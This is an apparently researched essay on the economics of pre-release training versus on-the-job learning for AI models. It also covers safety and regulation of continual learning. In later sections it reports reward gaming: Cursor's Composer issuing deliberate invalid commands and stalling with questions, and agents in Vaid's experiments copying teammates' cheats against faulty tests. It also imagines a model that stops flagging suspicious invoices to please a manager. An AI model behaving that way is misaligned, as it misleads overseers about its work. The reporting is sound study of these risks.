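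Building a million tasks might be harder than paying for them. At 50,000 a month, the work would take 20 months, and some of the first tasks would be out of date before the last were ready. Laboratories can buy more computing power much faster than they can increase the supply of careful task writers.

Kourabi and Patel describe replicas as one-time purchases that laboratories reuse for later models. But laboratories must repeat the practice for every new model, which costs $480 per task per run, or $480 million for the whole catalogue.

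This budget covers 100 tasks for each duty and doesn't account for differences in how employers carry it out. If each duty had 20 versions that each needed 100 tasks, the catalogue would cost $68 billion, and with 100 versions it would cost $340 billion. Even the higher figure is small compared with the wages of the world's knowledge workers, which Patel estimates at tens of trillions of dollars a year. But these totals don't show that some versions would serve a million workplaces and others only one.

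### How common a skill has to be

Suppose it costs *F* to train a skill into the model before release, and *L* for the model to learn the same skill in one deployment, meaning one workplace that uses it. If *n* deployments need the skill, central training costs *F* in total and learning on the job costs *nL*. Central training is cheaper when:

*n* > *F* / *L*

If *F* is $500,000 and *L* is $50, at least 10,000 deployments have to need the skill. At $3,400 per task, including practice, $500,000 pays for about 147 tasks. The $50 is a guess that might cover an hour of an employee's time correcting the model, plus some computing power. It would be far too low for a skill the model can learn only by making expensive mistakes.

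To see how far down the long tail central training pays, we also need to know how quickly skills become rare. A simple assumption is that *N*/*k* deployments need the *k*-th most common skill, where *N* is the total number of deployments. With 10 million deployments, all of them need the most common skill, 5 million need the next one, and 10,000 need the one ranked 1,000th. Putting *N*/*k* in place of *n* gives:

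*k* < *NL* / *F*

In this example, *NL*/*F* is 10 million × $50 / $500,000, or 1,000. A developer should train the 1,000 most common skills before release and leave the rest to be learned in each workplace.

Those 1,000 skills are a tiny part of the list, which has 10 million skills if it ends with those that only one deployment needs. The shares 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on add up to about 16.7, which is the number of skills the average deployment needs. About 7.5 of these are among the top 1,000, so central training would still meet about 45% of all needs. The table shows how this changes with the costs.

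| Case | *F* | *L* | Deployments needed to justify central training | Skills worth training centrally | Share of needs they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $500,000 | $50 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Environments cost a tenth as much | $50,000 | $50 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 59% |
| Learning on the job costs a tenth as much | $500,000 | $5 | 100,000 | 100 | 31% |
| Refreshes double the cost of central training | $1,000,000 | $50 | 20,000 | 500 | 41% |

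More skills are worth training once for everyone if environments get cheaper, and fewer if learning on the job does. If both became ten times cheaper, the number of skills would not change. Making environments alone ten times cheaper raises the share of needs met by this training by only 14 percentage points, because each additional skill serves fewer workplaces than the one before.

The developer has to keep replacing tasks as software and jobs change, which adds to *F*. If a fifth of a skill's tasks changed each year, keeping it current for five years would roughly double the cost. Each workplace would also have to teach its model again after these changes, which would raise *L*. The limit moves inward only if updating the central training raises *F* by a larger proportion than relearning at work raises *L*.

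In this example, combining the two methods is much cheaper than relying on either alone. Training all 10 million skills centrally would cost $5 trillion. Learning everything on the job would cost about $8.3 billion. Training the top 1,000 skills centrally and learning the rest at work would cost about $5.1 billion, including $0.5 billion for central training.

The result depends heavily on how quickly skills are assumed to become rare. If they became rare faster, so that only *N*/*k*² deployments needed the *k*-th most common skill, only 31 skills would be worth training centrally. Yet those 31 would meet about 98% of all needs, so learning on the job would hardly matter. Nobody has measured how many workplaces need each skill, and this may be the most useful thing for researchers to find out.

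The example also has one developer serving all 10 million deployments, whereas rival laboratories each pay for their own training. If five of them shared the market equally, each would have 2 million deployments, and central training would be worth the money only down to the 200th skill. Selling the same tasks to several laboratories would partly offset this by dividing the cost of writing them, but each laboratory would still pay for its own computing power.

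A model may also be unable to learn a skill on the job at any price. Without central training, a person would then have to do the work, so the developer should compare *F* with what the skill is worth to everyone who needs it. If it were worth $500 to each workplace, central training would be worth its cost for the 10,000 most common skills in the example. Rarer skills would go untrained until learning on the job improved. Developers could then also use it instead of simulation for some of the more common skills.

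### What copies of a model can share

The case for training centrally is that a model can be trained once for every workplace, while a firm has to teach each new clerk separately. In Patel's account, optimists think slow learning during training is tolerable because, although a model may need a million times as much data as a person, the cost is spread over billions of sessions. The $3.4 billion catalogue would add 34 cents to each of 10 billion sessions.

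Patel expects sharing knowledge between copies to be one of AI's main advantages, but he objects that much of the skill in a job is specific to one company. The biologist who looks for macrophages on her own lab's slides needs a skill specific to that lab, so *n* is 1. Training a model centrally for $500,000 would make sense only if having it learn from her cost more than that.

Thousands of laboratories need to recognise macrophages, so a developer could train a model on slides from many of them. The model would then have to learn only what is peculiar to this biologist's slides. The objection applies to that last part, but not necessarily to the whole skill. Central training can be worthwhile even for a skill that nobody else has in exactly the same form, if it shortens what is left to learn.

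The same reasoning supports paying for practice that teaches models how to learn. In the starting example, lowering *L* from $50 to $5 for every skill would cut the combined cost from about $5.1 billion to $0.6 billion, so training that had this effect would be worth up to $4.5 billion. The illustrative catalogue costs less than that, but nobody knows whether a catalogue would make learning ten times cheaper.

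### Fixed costs and the tasks left to people

Economists have studied similar trade-offs in computer vision, where a firm might train a model to spot faults in its products. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) assumes that most industrial users start from a free pretrained model and train it further for their own task, so they pay only for the further training. That cost depends on how much data they use, how large the model is and how long they train it.

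*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2025) models the US economy around this kind of fixed cost. It finds that differences in scale account for about three-quarters of the variation in AI's comparative advantage across tasks. Large firms therefore adopt computer vision first. The model projects that by 2035, 23% of firms, employing about 60% of workers, will use computer vision. Because the model is fitted to adoption in 2023, it may understate how fast today's AI will spread.

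Developers of language models can get around part of this problem by serving many small firms at once. Ten thousand builders with one clerk each are worth as much to a developer as one enormous customer if they all enter invoices the same way. But when only one builder has a particular rule, only that builder's size matters. The case for investing is also weaker where wages are low, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that some of the jobs that look easiest to simulate are among the lower-paid.

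Training can also reduce the cost of every later use. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, computing power spent on training isn't available for running "digital workers", but an AI system with too little training for a task needs much more computing power each time it does the task. Similarly, if an accounts model had to reread the firm's handbook in every session, and this added 5 cents each time, a firm with 1,000 sessions a year would pay $50 every year instead of paying once for training.

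*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which, every time anyone performs a task, the work produces more data for training AI on that task. Each task goes to whichever is cheaper, people or AI. AI's productivity at a task is proportional to *A*^*η*, where *A* is the amount of useful data about the task and *η* is between 0 and 1. If *η* is 0.5, AI needs four times as much data to become twice as productive. Where AI can't yet do a task at all, experts have to supply the first data separately, which Farboodi and colleagues compare to a cold start.

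AI does more of the tasks for which it has plenty of data, and doing them produces more data. Whether it eventually takes over the tasks with little data depends partly on how easily one task can substitute for another. If customers need a fairly balanced mix, the tasks with little data still have to be done, and AI eventually takes them over. If tasks substitute for one another easily, production can concentrate on those AI already does well, and people may keep doing the rest indefinitely.

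Full automation is also slow to finish in this model when the total amount of capital is fixed. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of time, for example, the share in year 4 would halve by year 16 and halve again by year 64. People keep doing this "fat tail" of tasks, even where AI could do them, because their labour is cheaper than AI at the current price of computing power. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate, the model produces explosive growth instead.

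If data about each task helps AI learn others, even through a long chain of related tasks, this transfer eventually lets AI take over all of them. But AI may take over a core of closely related tasks early and reach tasks with little in common with the rest much later. Accounting and data entry might belong to that core, while one firm's unusual approval process might not.

Two assumptions make the model more favourable to central training than real workplaces are. It assumes that data stays useful permanently, although software and rules change. It also assumes that a task is the same at every firm, so data from one firm can improve a model that all of them use. Farboodi and colleagues offer a theory and don't estimate dates, so their work is more useful for understanding what could keep humans doing the tasks in the tail than for predicting how long they will do them.

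### Separate weights and who owns what they learn

The $50 for learning on the job doesn't include the cost of storing what the model has learned. If learning changes the weights, each customer may need a separate version of the model. Patel uses Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, as a reference. At 16 bits per weight, a full copy takes about 140 gigabytes, so 10 million copies would take about 1.4 billion gigabytes.

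Storage is the smaller part of this cost. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte a month, one copy would cost about $34 a year to store. But a copy can answer requests only while its weights are in the memory of the chips that run it. A shared model can handle many customers' requests together, while a separate copy can serve only its owner. If a copy needs two chips at $2 an hour each, keeping it ready all year would cost about $35,000, which only a fairly large employer could justify.

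Developers can avoid most of this cost by storing only a small set of changes for each customer and applying them to shared weights. They can also cut it substantially by loading a customer's version only when someone needs it, though this causes a delay. With either method, they would still have to check that each customer's version worked properly, whereas they can test a shared model once.

Keeping what a model learns in its context, instead of updating its weights, also costs money. By Patel's figures, Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its context. After a little over 400,000 tokens, a single session would need as much memory as a full copy of the model. Newer designs use less, but a model that had to keep months of work in its context could still be expensive to run.

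Merging what each copy learns into the shared model would remove the need for separate versions. Patel describes Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents could go out to work and then bring what they learned back to a "hive mind". A skill might then cost little more than *L* to learn the first time, plus the cost of merging it, and nothing for the next workplace that needed it. Developers would have much less reason to simulate moderately rare skills. Merging wouldn't help with a rule that only one firm has, because no other firm would use it.

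Merging what models learn in different workplaces would also raise the question of who owns it. If a builder's clerk teaches a model how to spot suppliers who overcharge, a merged model could offer the same skill to the builder's competitors. The builder would have given up staff time and put up with mistakes while the model learned, and the clerk might have helped to automate their own job. Farboodi and colleagues find that markets generally produce the wrong mix of data, because firms don't consider how their work adds to the data available to everyone. Paying employers for what their models learn might help, but a firm would probably still refuse to share whatever gives it an advantage. Laboratories do much the same when they pay four or five times the normal price for exclusive tasks.

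Ownership also matters when an employer changes models. A new model's weights don't contain what the old model learned at work, even if both come from the same developer. An employer that has kept a record of its corrections could use it to train the new model, but one whose lessons exist only in the developer's old weights would have to pay *L* again for every skill. A laboratory that owns its environments is in a better position because it can reuse them to train its next model.

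## What is left to learn on the job, and how models could learn it

An AI lab can reuse a training environment for its next model, but it can only include what somebody has recorded and enough customers need. The finance director's new approval rule meets neither condition if she announced it in a meeting at one building firm. The biologist's slides in Patel's example are similar, because someone has to show the model what a macrophage looks like on a slide prepared her lab's way.

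A manager's taste is hard to pass on. Dwarkesh Patel employs video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like and which trade-offs he would make. He wrote in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that they became extremely good by noticing many small things themselves. He probably couldn't write down what they learned as a set of rules, so a supplier of simulated workplaces couldn't turn it into a grader either.

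### What a model can pick up by reading

Amodei thinks a model can read much of what a new employee would take months to absorb. He told Patel that customers seldom complain that Claude Code is unfamiliar with their codebase (all the code of a project). A new programmer might need six months to understand it, while the model reads it into its context and starts work. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusual kind of external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one.

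Amodei suggested that a model could learn the video editor's job by studying Patel's past interviews and edits and what people say on Twitter about the episodes, then asking him and his staff questions. Amodei guessed there was a roughly even chance that this would work within one to three years.

Coding agents have got a long way by reading, as the speed-up METR found inside Anthropic suggests. But even a codebase leaves things out. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a task that depended on an agreement between two parts of a program. The agreement appeared nowhere in the requirement, the function's definition or the code it relied on. The agent handed in a well-organised solution that failed every test. It saw no sign that anything was missing, so it had no reason to search further or ask.

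Offices have more of these gaps. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) found that agents in real teams misunderstood unstated norms about shared documents and who does what. One agent treated an executive as a front-line responder because the executive was in the organisation. Agents also had trouble recognising that access to information didn't give them permission to share it. Their colleagues lost time correcting these mistakes.

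Having more to read can also make the work harder. *WorkWorlds* (2026) assembled a company's materials before having two experts write eight tasks for employees in six positions. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when given files the experts had picked for each task, but 68.0% when given everything the employee could see. Eight tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Still, Amodei's method depends on a model finding the relevant edit or email among years of irrelevant ones, and most tests provide relevant material that has already been selected.

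### Tests of the first days in a job

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tests agents as new employees in a simulated workplace. Its benchmark, Trainee-Bench, has 50 scenarios, each with two to six tasks such as auditing transactions or attending a meeting. The instructions leave out essential information, such as a password or something a colleague would mention only if asked, so the agent has to find it in the files or by talking to simulated colleagues. Gemini 3 Flash did best in the original comparison, completing 35% of tasks. GLM-5, which Fu and colleagues added later, completed 45%.

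Fu and colleagues also tested learning from experience. An agent worked through a set of tasks on one day, received feedback on the steps it had missed, and wrote down lessons. The next day it got the same kinds of task with new details. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and with DeepSeek-R1 it fell from 0.36 to 0.33. Scores dropped on easy tasks and rose slightly on hard ones. Their explanation is that a lesson about the first day's mistake didn't help when the agent went wrong at a different step the next day, and could mislead it. The task details differed between the two days, so some of the fall may be due to chance.

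Hints from a person helped GPT-4o far more than learning from its own experience did. On a set of hard tasks, hints raised its score from 0.24 to 0.83, while repeated rounds of learning from experience added only 0.04. GPT-4o is now very old, but newer models show the same pattern. In *NormGym* (2026), an agent joins a group that follows a norm nobody has told it about. Claude Opus 5 completed its task 95.7% of the time, but completed it while following the norm only 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did both in 44.0% of cases, and in 90.7% once the researchers told it the norm. These models can follow a local norm well enough but have trouble working out what it is.

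Models do much better when the feedback is clear. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a game about which actions characters will like or resent, depending on their traits. Over five episodes, Kimi K3's best score averaged 91.7, about the same as the best human player's 91.2. Opus 5 peaked at 90.3 but averaged 63.8 across the episodes, compared with the human's 44.5, so it did well sooner. But the game gives a score after every episode, while an accounts clerk may go months without hearing that a supplier found her emails rude.

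The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is the largest of the newer tests. It has 120 "ladders", each with five assignments in one role, where later assignments build on earlier ones. In one ladder, an engineer lists the bug fixes that an old chip design needs, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, get security approval and write notes for customers. An agent must satisfy every item on an assignment's checklist, about 27 items, before it can go on to the next. Given one chance to revise each piece of work after feedback, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of assignments and completed 23.3% of ladders.

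The pass rate for whole ladders is low mostly because an agent has to pass five hard assignments in a row. Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the second through fifth assignments it reached, so it wasn't getting steadily worse. These rates don't show whether it was learning. The agents kept their notes throughout, and the researchers point out that measuring the notes' contribution would require a second run with the notes wiped before each ladder.

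### Keeping the history or writing notes

The table lists several ways a model can retain a lesson, ordered by how deeply each one changes the model. The last three all change the weights and differ mainly in whose experience they use and how they use it.

| Method | Where the lesson stays | Experience needed | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The session's memory | A single correction may do | Memory on the chips | The lesson ends with the session |
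| Saved notes | Text outside the model | A single correction may do | Searching and tidying the notes | Notes go out of date or omit the reason |
| Training for one customer | That customer's weights | More than one session usually supplies | Running and testing a separate version | Too little data, and forgetting |
| Updates pooled over all users | Everyone's weights | Millions of similar interactions | Constant training and testing | Local customs get lost |
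| Self-distillation | One customer's weights or everyone's | A session in which the model already learned the lesson | A training run and new tests | Forgetting, or keeping a wrong lesson |

Amodei compares a million tokens of context to days or weeks of human reading. If a million tokens held a week's work, six months would take 26 million. Patel says Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes of memory per token, so six months of context for a single worker would fill about 8.3 terabytes. Newer designs need much less memory, and Amodei calls longer contexts an engineering problem. He says models get worse at long contexts partly because developers train them on shorter ones.

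Over shorter periods, simply keeping the whole history works surprisingly well. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents sequences of related problems, such as 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with odd column names. They ran each system with and without its earlier experience, and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

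A system that scored 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, would have a gain of 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, when it kept its full history. It gained 18.2% with a notepad it maintained itself, at about the same cost. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history at $18 a run, but only 8.6% at $63 a run with a more elaborate system that maintains a playbook.

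The sequences have at most 90 problems, so the result doesn't show that a full history would still work after six months. The systems also had trouble with change. In the database problem, a migration halfway through renames the tables, and Asawa and colleagues found that systems often held on to early beliefs even when feedback showed they were wrong. An agent that had learned the old approval rule could likewise keep applying it despite feedback.

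Notes can be more useful when the same problem comes back. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had agents attempt 97 banking tasks four times each, with about 700 policy documents to search. After each attempt, the agent could save a rule about what to do and when. Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with notes as without them when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it was also given the correct actions after a failure. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

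Tablan and colleagues sell a memory product, and their test favors it. The feedback was always right, and the tasks were repeated unchanged, so the notes could record much of the answer. A clerk's next invoice will have a different amount and perhaps a different complication. But the notes also helped models that hadn't written them. Mistral's success rate rose by about 22 percentage points when it read Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose by about 7 when it read Mistral's. Any firm that keeps its lessons as notes can therefore keep much of their benefit when it switches to a new model.

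A person or program also has to decide what goes into the notes. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) gives this job to a second agent, which studies a few dozen example cases and tries changes to the first agent's setup one at a time. Summarizing a long history is riskier. Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which it lost 60% of the facts. In Patel's 2025 example, Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out why they had made it.

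Patel also doubts that notes can convey a skill. He imagines teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and writing advice for the next. However good the advice became, no student would play well on the first try. The analogy is persuasive for taste but much weaker for the finance director's rule, which fits in one sentence. A language model also differs from these students because it has already learned to write, code and use a spreadsheet before it reads its first note.

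### Training for one customer or for everyone

Changing a model's weights could give it the practice that Patel's saxophone students lack, but one customer rarely provides enough practice. Patel says a person may learn plenty from a single session that contains far too little data for ordinary training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's 2025 essay that this is a difference of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He thought some supervised training with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

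Suppliers have little incentive to train a model for a single firm. Interconnects points out that economies of scale push large laboratories towards a few models for many users. Training on one firm's invoices could also make the model worse at other tasks it used to do well.

Pooling the experience of all users solves the shortage of data. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model at the coding company Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the method, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average:

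0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion is therefore worth making only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. Cursor releases an updated model, collects users' reactions to it for the next update, and can repeat this every one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but saw fewer bad ones.

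Cursor later applied this approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from real sessions. The company tests each new version before release to check that it hasn't become worse. In a comparison with real users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but they came after extensive simulated practice. Jackson and colleagues say that the user is much harder to simulate than the user's computer, which can be copied quite well.

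Composer also found ways to cheat on live work. Cursor at first threw out any attempt that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. A new clerk who doesn't know the approval rule should ask about it, but shouldn't ask about every invoice. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

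Pooled learning works for preferences that most users share. Suppose 70% of builders record invoices under the date printed on them and 30% under the day they arrive. Feedback from all of them would push the shared model towards the printed date, and the minority would have to correct it more often than before. At best, the model would learn to look for signs of which custom applies. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would pool feedback from one firm's staff instead of the whole market.

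### Teaching the weights what the session learned

On-policy self-distillation tries to get more out of less experience. It uses the same model in two roles. The "teacher" has the whole session in its context, including, say, the finance director's correction, while the "student" has only the task. Training works as follows:

1. The student attempts the task without the session's context.
2. At each word, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible next word, given what the student has written so far.
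3. An algorithm changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

A common measure of the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the student gives option *i* a probability of *s*ᵢ and the teacher gives it *t*ᵢ, the divergence is the sum of *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*t*ᵢ) over all the options. Suppose the student has reached the decision on the £5,400 invoice, and gives "pay" 80% and "hold" 20%. The teacher, which has seen the new rule, gives them 5% and 95%. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.95), or about 1.9. At the supplier's name, the two would agree, so the divergence would be close to zero. The training therefore concentrates on the decision that the correction changed.

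No grader has to score the result, and the student gets information at every word instead of one reward at the end. Training the student to reproduce the session's transcript would be much cruder. As Patel says, people don't get better at a job by memorising everything that happened each day. One weakness he mentions is that once the student makes a mistake, the teacher is commenting on an attempt it would never have produced itself, though the teacher may be able to rewrite the attempt from that point.

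A more basic limit is that the teacher can transfer only what it picked up in the session. The results from NormGym and Trainee-Bench suggest that it will often miss the rule unless a person points it out.

The method should also cause less forgetting, because the student trains on its own attempts and changes only where its predictions differ from the teacher's. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) developed a version that gives the teacher a demonstration. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) reports that this causes less forgetting than ordinary supervised training. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) is more cautious and describes nearly seamless learning as a claim by the method's developers.

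How far the model drifts depends on the context given to its teacher. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained a small model with nine kinds of teacher context. They varied the content (a demonstration, feedback or a rephrasing) and its source (an outside source, the model itself, or the model itself with a check). The range of drift per word was about five times as wide across types of content as across sources. A firm that wants its model to learn from corrections without losing other skills would therefore have to choose the content of the teacher's context carefully.

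Once a lesson is in the weights, the model also no longer has to reread it, which is the purpose of *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026). But a firm that distilled its handbook this way would have to do so again whenever the handbook changed, and it is much harder to remove an outdated habit from the weights than to delete an outdated note.

### What developers had shipped by late 2026

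Leading products still relied on context and notes. The *Continual Learning Exam* describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as agents that save memories and reusable skills by set procedures, with some freedom to choose what to keep. Cursor was updating weights from live use several times a day, but the same updates went to all its users. Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning, meaning a single model learning on the job, within a year or two, a period that has not yet ended.

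Patel's production team now uses notes of this kind. A paid advertisement on his podcast in September 2026 describes how xAI's Grok Bot reads his comments on a rough cut, consults a file of his preferences and suggests edits, which he reviews. Two months later, he still said GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor, so the file evidently hasn't replaced what his editors know.

### Practice built from real work

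Developers can also turn records of real work into new environments. Cursor already makes training tasks from its users' data, and the *Continual Learning Exam* suggests using its ladders to train models as well as to test them. A laboratory could collect a thousand firms' corrections about invoices and build tasks from them for its next model, so every later customer would start with a model that had already learned from those corrections. This works for problems that many firms share, but the firms that supplied the corrections would have to wait for the next release to benefit.

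Patel describes a more radical version, which he calls "dreaming", in which a model builds practice for a single user. After learning the finance director's rule, the model might write a copy of the payment program, invent 200 invoices above and below the £500 limit, practise on them and update its weights. His precedent is EfficientZero, a model that plays Atari games. After two hours on an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner who had played for the same time, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each real step. In 2025 Patel thought building its own practice sounded really hard for a model. By June 2026 he considered it a possible new way of scaling AI, though still speculative, since an office is far harder to simulate than a game.

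Dreaming would also be a waste of money for learning a simple rule. At the price Erdil and colleagues assumed, 64 attempts at a single advanced task cost $480, whereas a note costs almost nothing. Dreaming makes more sense for valuable skills that nobody can put into words, but the model would have the most trouble writing a grader for those. If it misunderstood Patel's taste, it would build an environment that rewarded the misunderstanding, then practise until the mistake was a habit. It would need to check its practice against his reactions fairly often, and each check uses up some of the real experience that dreaming is supposed to save.

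A laboratory that builds practice environments from deployment has accepted that not everything can be learned before release, because the rule, the slides and the editor's taste reach the model only through work. But this doesn't prove Sutton and Javed right, because the model still learns much of this material in a simulator. Patel's dilemma depends on the assumption that learning on the job would make practice pointless, whereas here a model has to be good at building and using practice in order to learn on the job.

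People still disagree about how much of the remaining employer-specific knowledge has to go into the weights. When the missing knowledge is a fact or a rule, models already do well once somebody tells them, and a note is easy to write, correct and move to another model. Firms with high turnover similarly write things down for their staff. The case for changing weights rests on judgement and taste, which may be a small part of a clerk's job and most of an editor's. Nobody has published a comparison of a model that keeps notes on one employer's preferences for six months with one whose weights change as it works. Without that comparison, Patel's saxophone analogy and Amodei's codebase example, which is a favourable case, can't settle the disagreement.

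## Whether finishing all learning before release is safer

A company can read its model's notes and delete a bad one, but nobody can do that with billions of weights. This is a reason to stop changing the weights before release, even if a model that kept learning would get better at the job. The safety case goes:

1. Before release, the developer and outside evaluators test one particular set of weights.
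2. The weights don't change afterwards, so customers use the model that the evaluators tested.
3. Every copy has the same weights, so a test of one copy counts for all of them.
4. When something goes wrong, engineers can trace the fault to a version and try to reproduce it.
5. The developer can withdraw that version and bring back an earlier one.

Conclusion: faults in a fixed model are easier to find before release and easier to correct afterwards.

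The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that loses these advantages because its weights change whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. In tests before release, it refuses to write malware. It then works with security researchers and learns more about breaking into software. Other users object to its refusals, often for legitimate reasons, so it learns to refuse less. After six months, the model in use no longer matches the one in the evaluators' report, although nobody attacked it. The mechanism is plausible because the same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training, and new training can overwrite either.

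A developer can also choose what a model practises before release, but has much less control over what a workplace rewards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with people who become less honest about their time when their pay depends on billable hours. A model that handles accounts and learns from its manager's reactions might stop mentioning suspicious invoices if he is happier when it doesn't. The post adds that a model may reach an odd conclusion when reasoning about conflicts between its goals. A fixed model without saved notes loses that conclusion when the session ends, but a model that learns could keep it.

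In February 2026, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Dario Amodei how firmly values would hold in millions of agents that interact with one another. Amodei replied that a lot could go wrong because the agents meet so many situations, but that fixed weights make them like the same person each time, which has made alignment easier. He said that learning on the job would introduce "all these new alignment problems".

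He doubted that AI needs continual learning, and suggested that doing without it might make AI safe. He thought countries might even agree by treaty to take one path rather than another. He remained sceptical about such a treaty, but said the idea "at least doesn't seem dead on arrival". When he spoke to Patel that month, he also sounded optimistic about solving continual learning. The two statements are compatible, because a laboratory can work on a method without releasing it, but they don't suggest that Anthropic had ruled out continual learning.

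### Rules written for a finished product

Much of today's oversight depends on the first two steps of the case. A government institute receives a model, tests whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and writes a report. If the model keeps learning, the report slowly goes out of date. Repeating the tests constantly would be expensive, and the model might learn from the tests how to pass them.

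Some laws also decide which models to regulate by how much computing power was used to train them. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, gives the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples. He points out that this measure becomes less reliable if a model can gain abilities afterwards, for instance by working in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory.

The AI Act allows for systems that keep learning after release. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that result from learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in advance. Under *Recital 128*, the original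 assessment must also have covered them.

A provider could meet this condition for a recruitment system by saying it will retrain the system every month on new applications and keep its accuracy within stated limits. A provider could hardly list in advance everything a general office assistant might learn from its colleagues. The exemption therefore suits narrow learning much better than the kind of learning a new employee does.

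The Act also requires providers of learning systems to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes part of what it learns from next. For example, a recruitment system that learned from the careers of people it had shortlisted would never learn that some of the candidates it rejected were good. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This is simpler when all copies are the same version than when a thousand copies have each learned something different.

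The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the provisions on learning systems did not change. The high-risk duties will start to apply on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by product regulation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

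The line between a permitted change and a substantial modification is still unclear. The Commission was preparing guidelines on this when *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) described some hard cases. In one, a hospital uses AI systems from different suppliers. One system estimates each patient's risk from an operation, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first system's supplier retrains it on data from newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. But the alarms depended on the old estimates, so they may now work worse, even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

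It can also be hard to say who is responsible. Under the Act, an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose daily use of a model gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent didn't mean to cause this and probably couldn't have detected it. The laboratory knows how to detect it but no longer controls what the model learns.

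US regulators treat medical devices in much the same way. Under a December 2022 law, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer doesn't need new approval for changes that follow the plan. This approach also works when the manufacturer can state the limits of the device's learning beforehand.

### The same weights can behave differently

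Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour, because a model also responds to what it reads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with released models whose weights never changed. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

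Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These agents all used GPT-5.6 Luna. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models:

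| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

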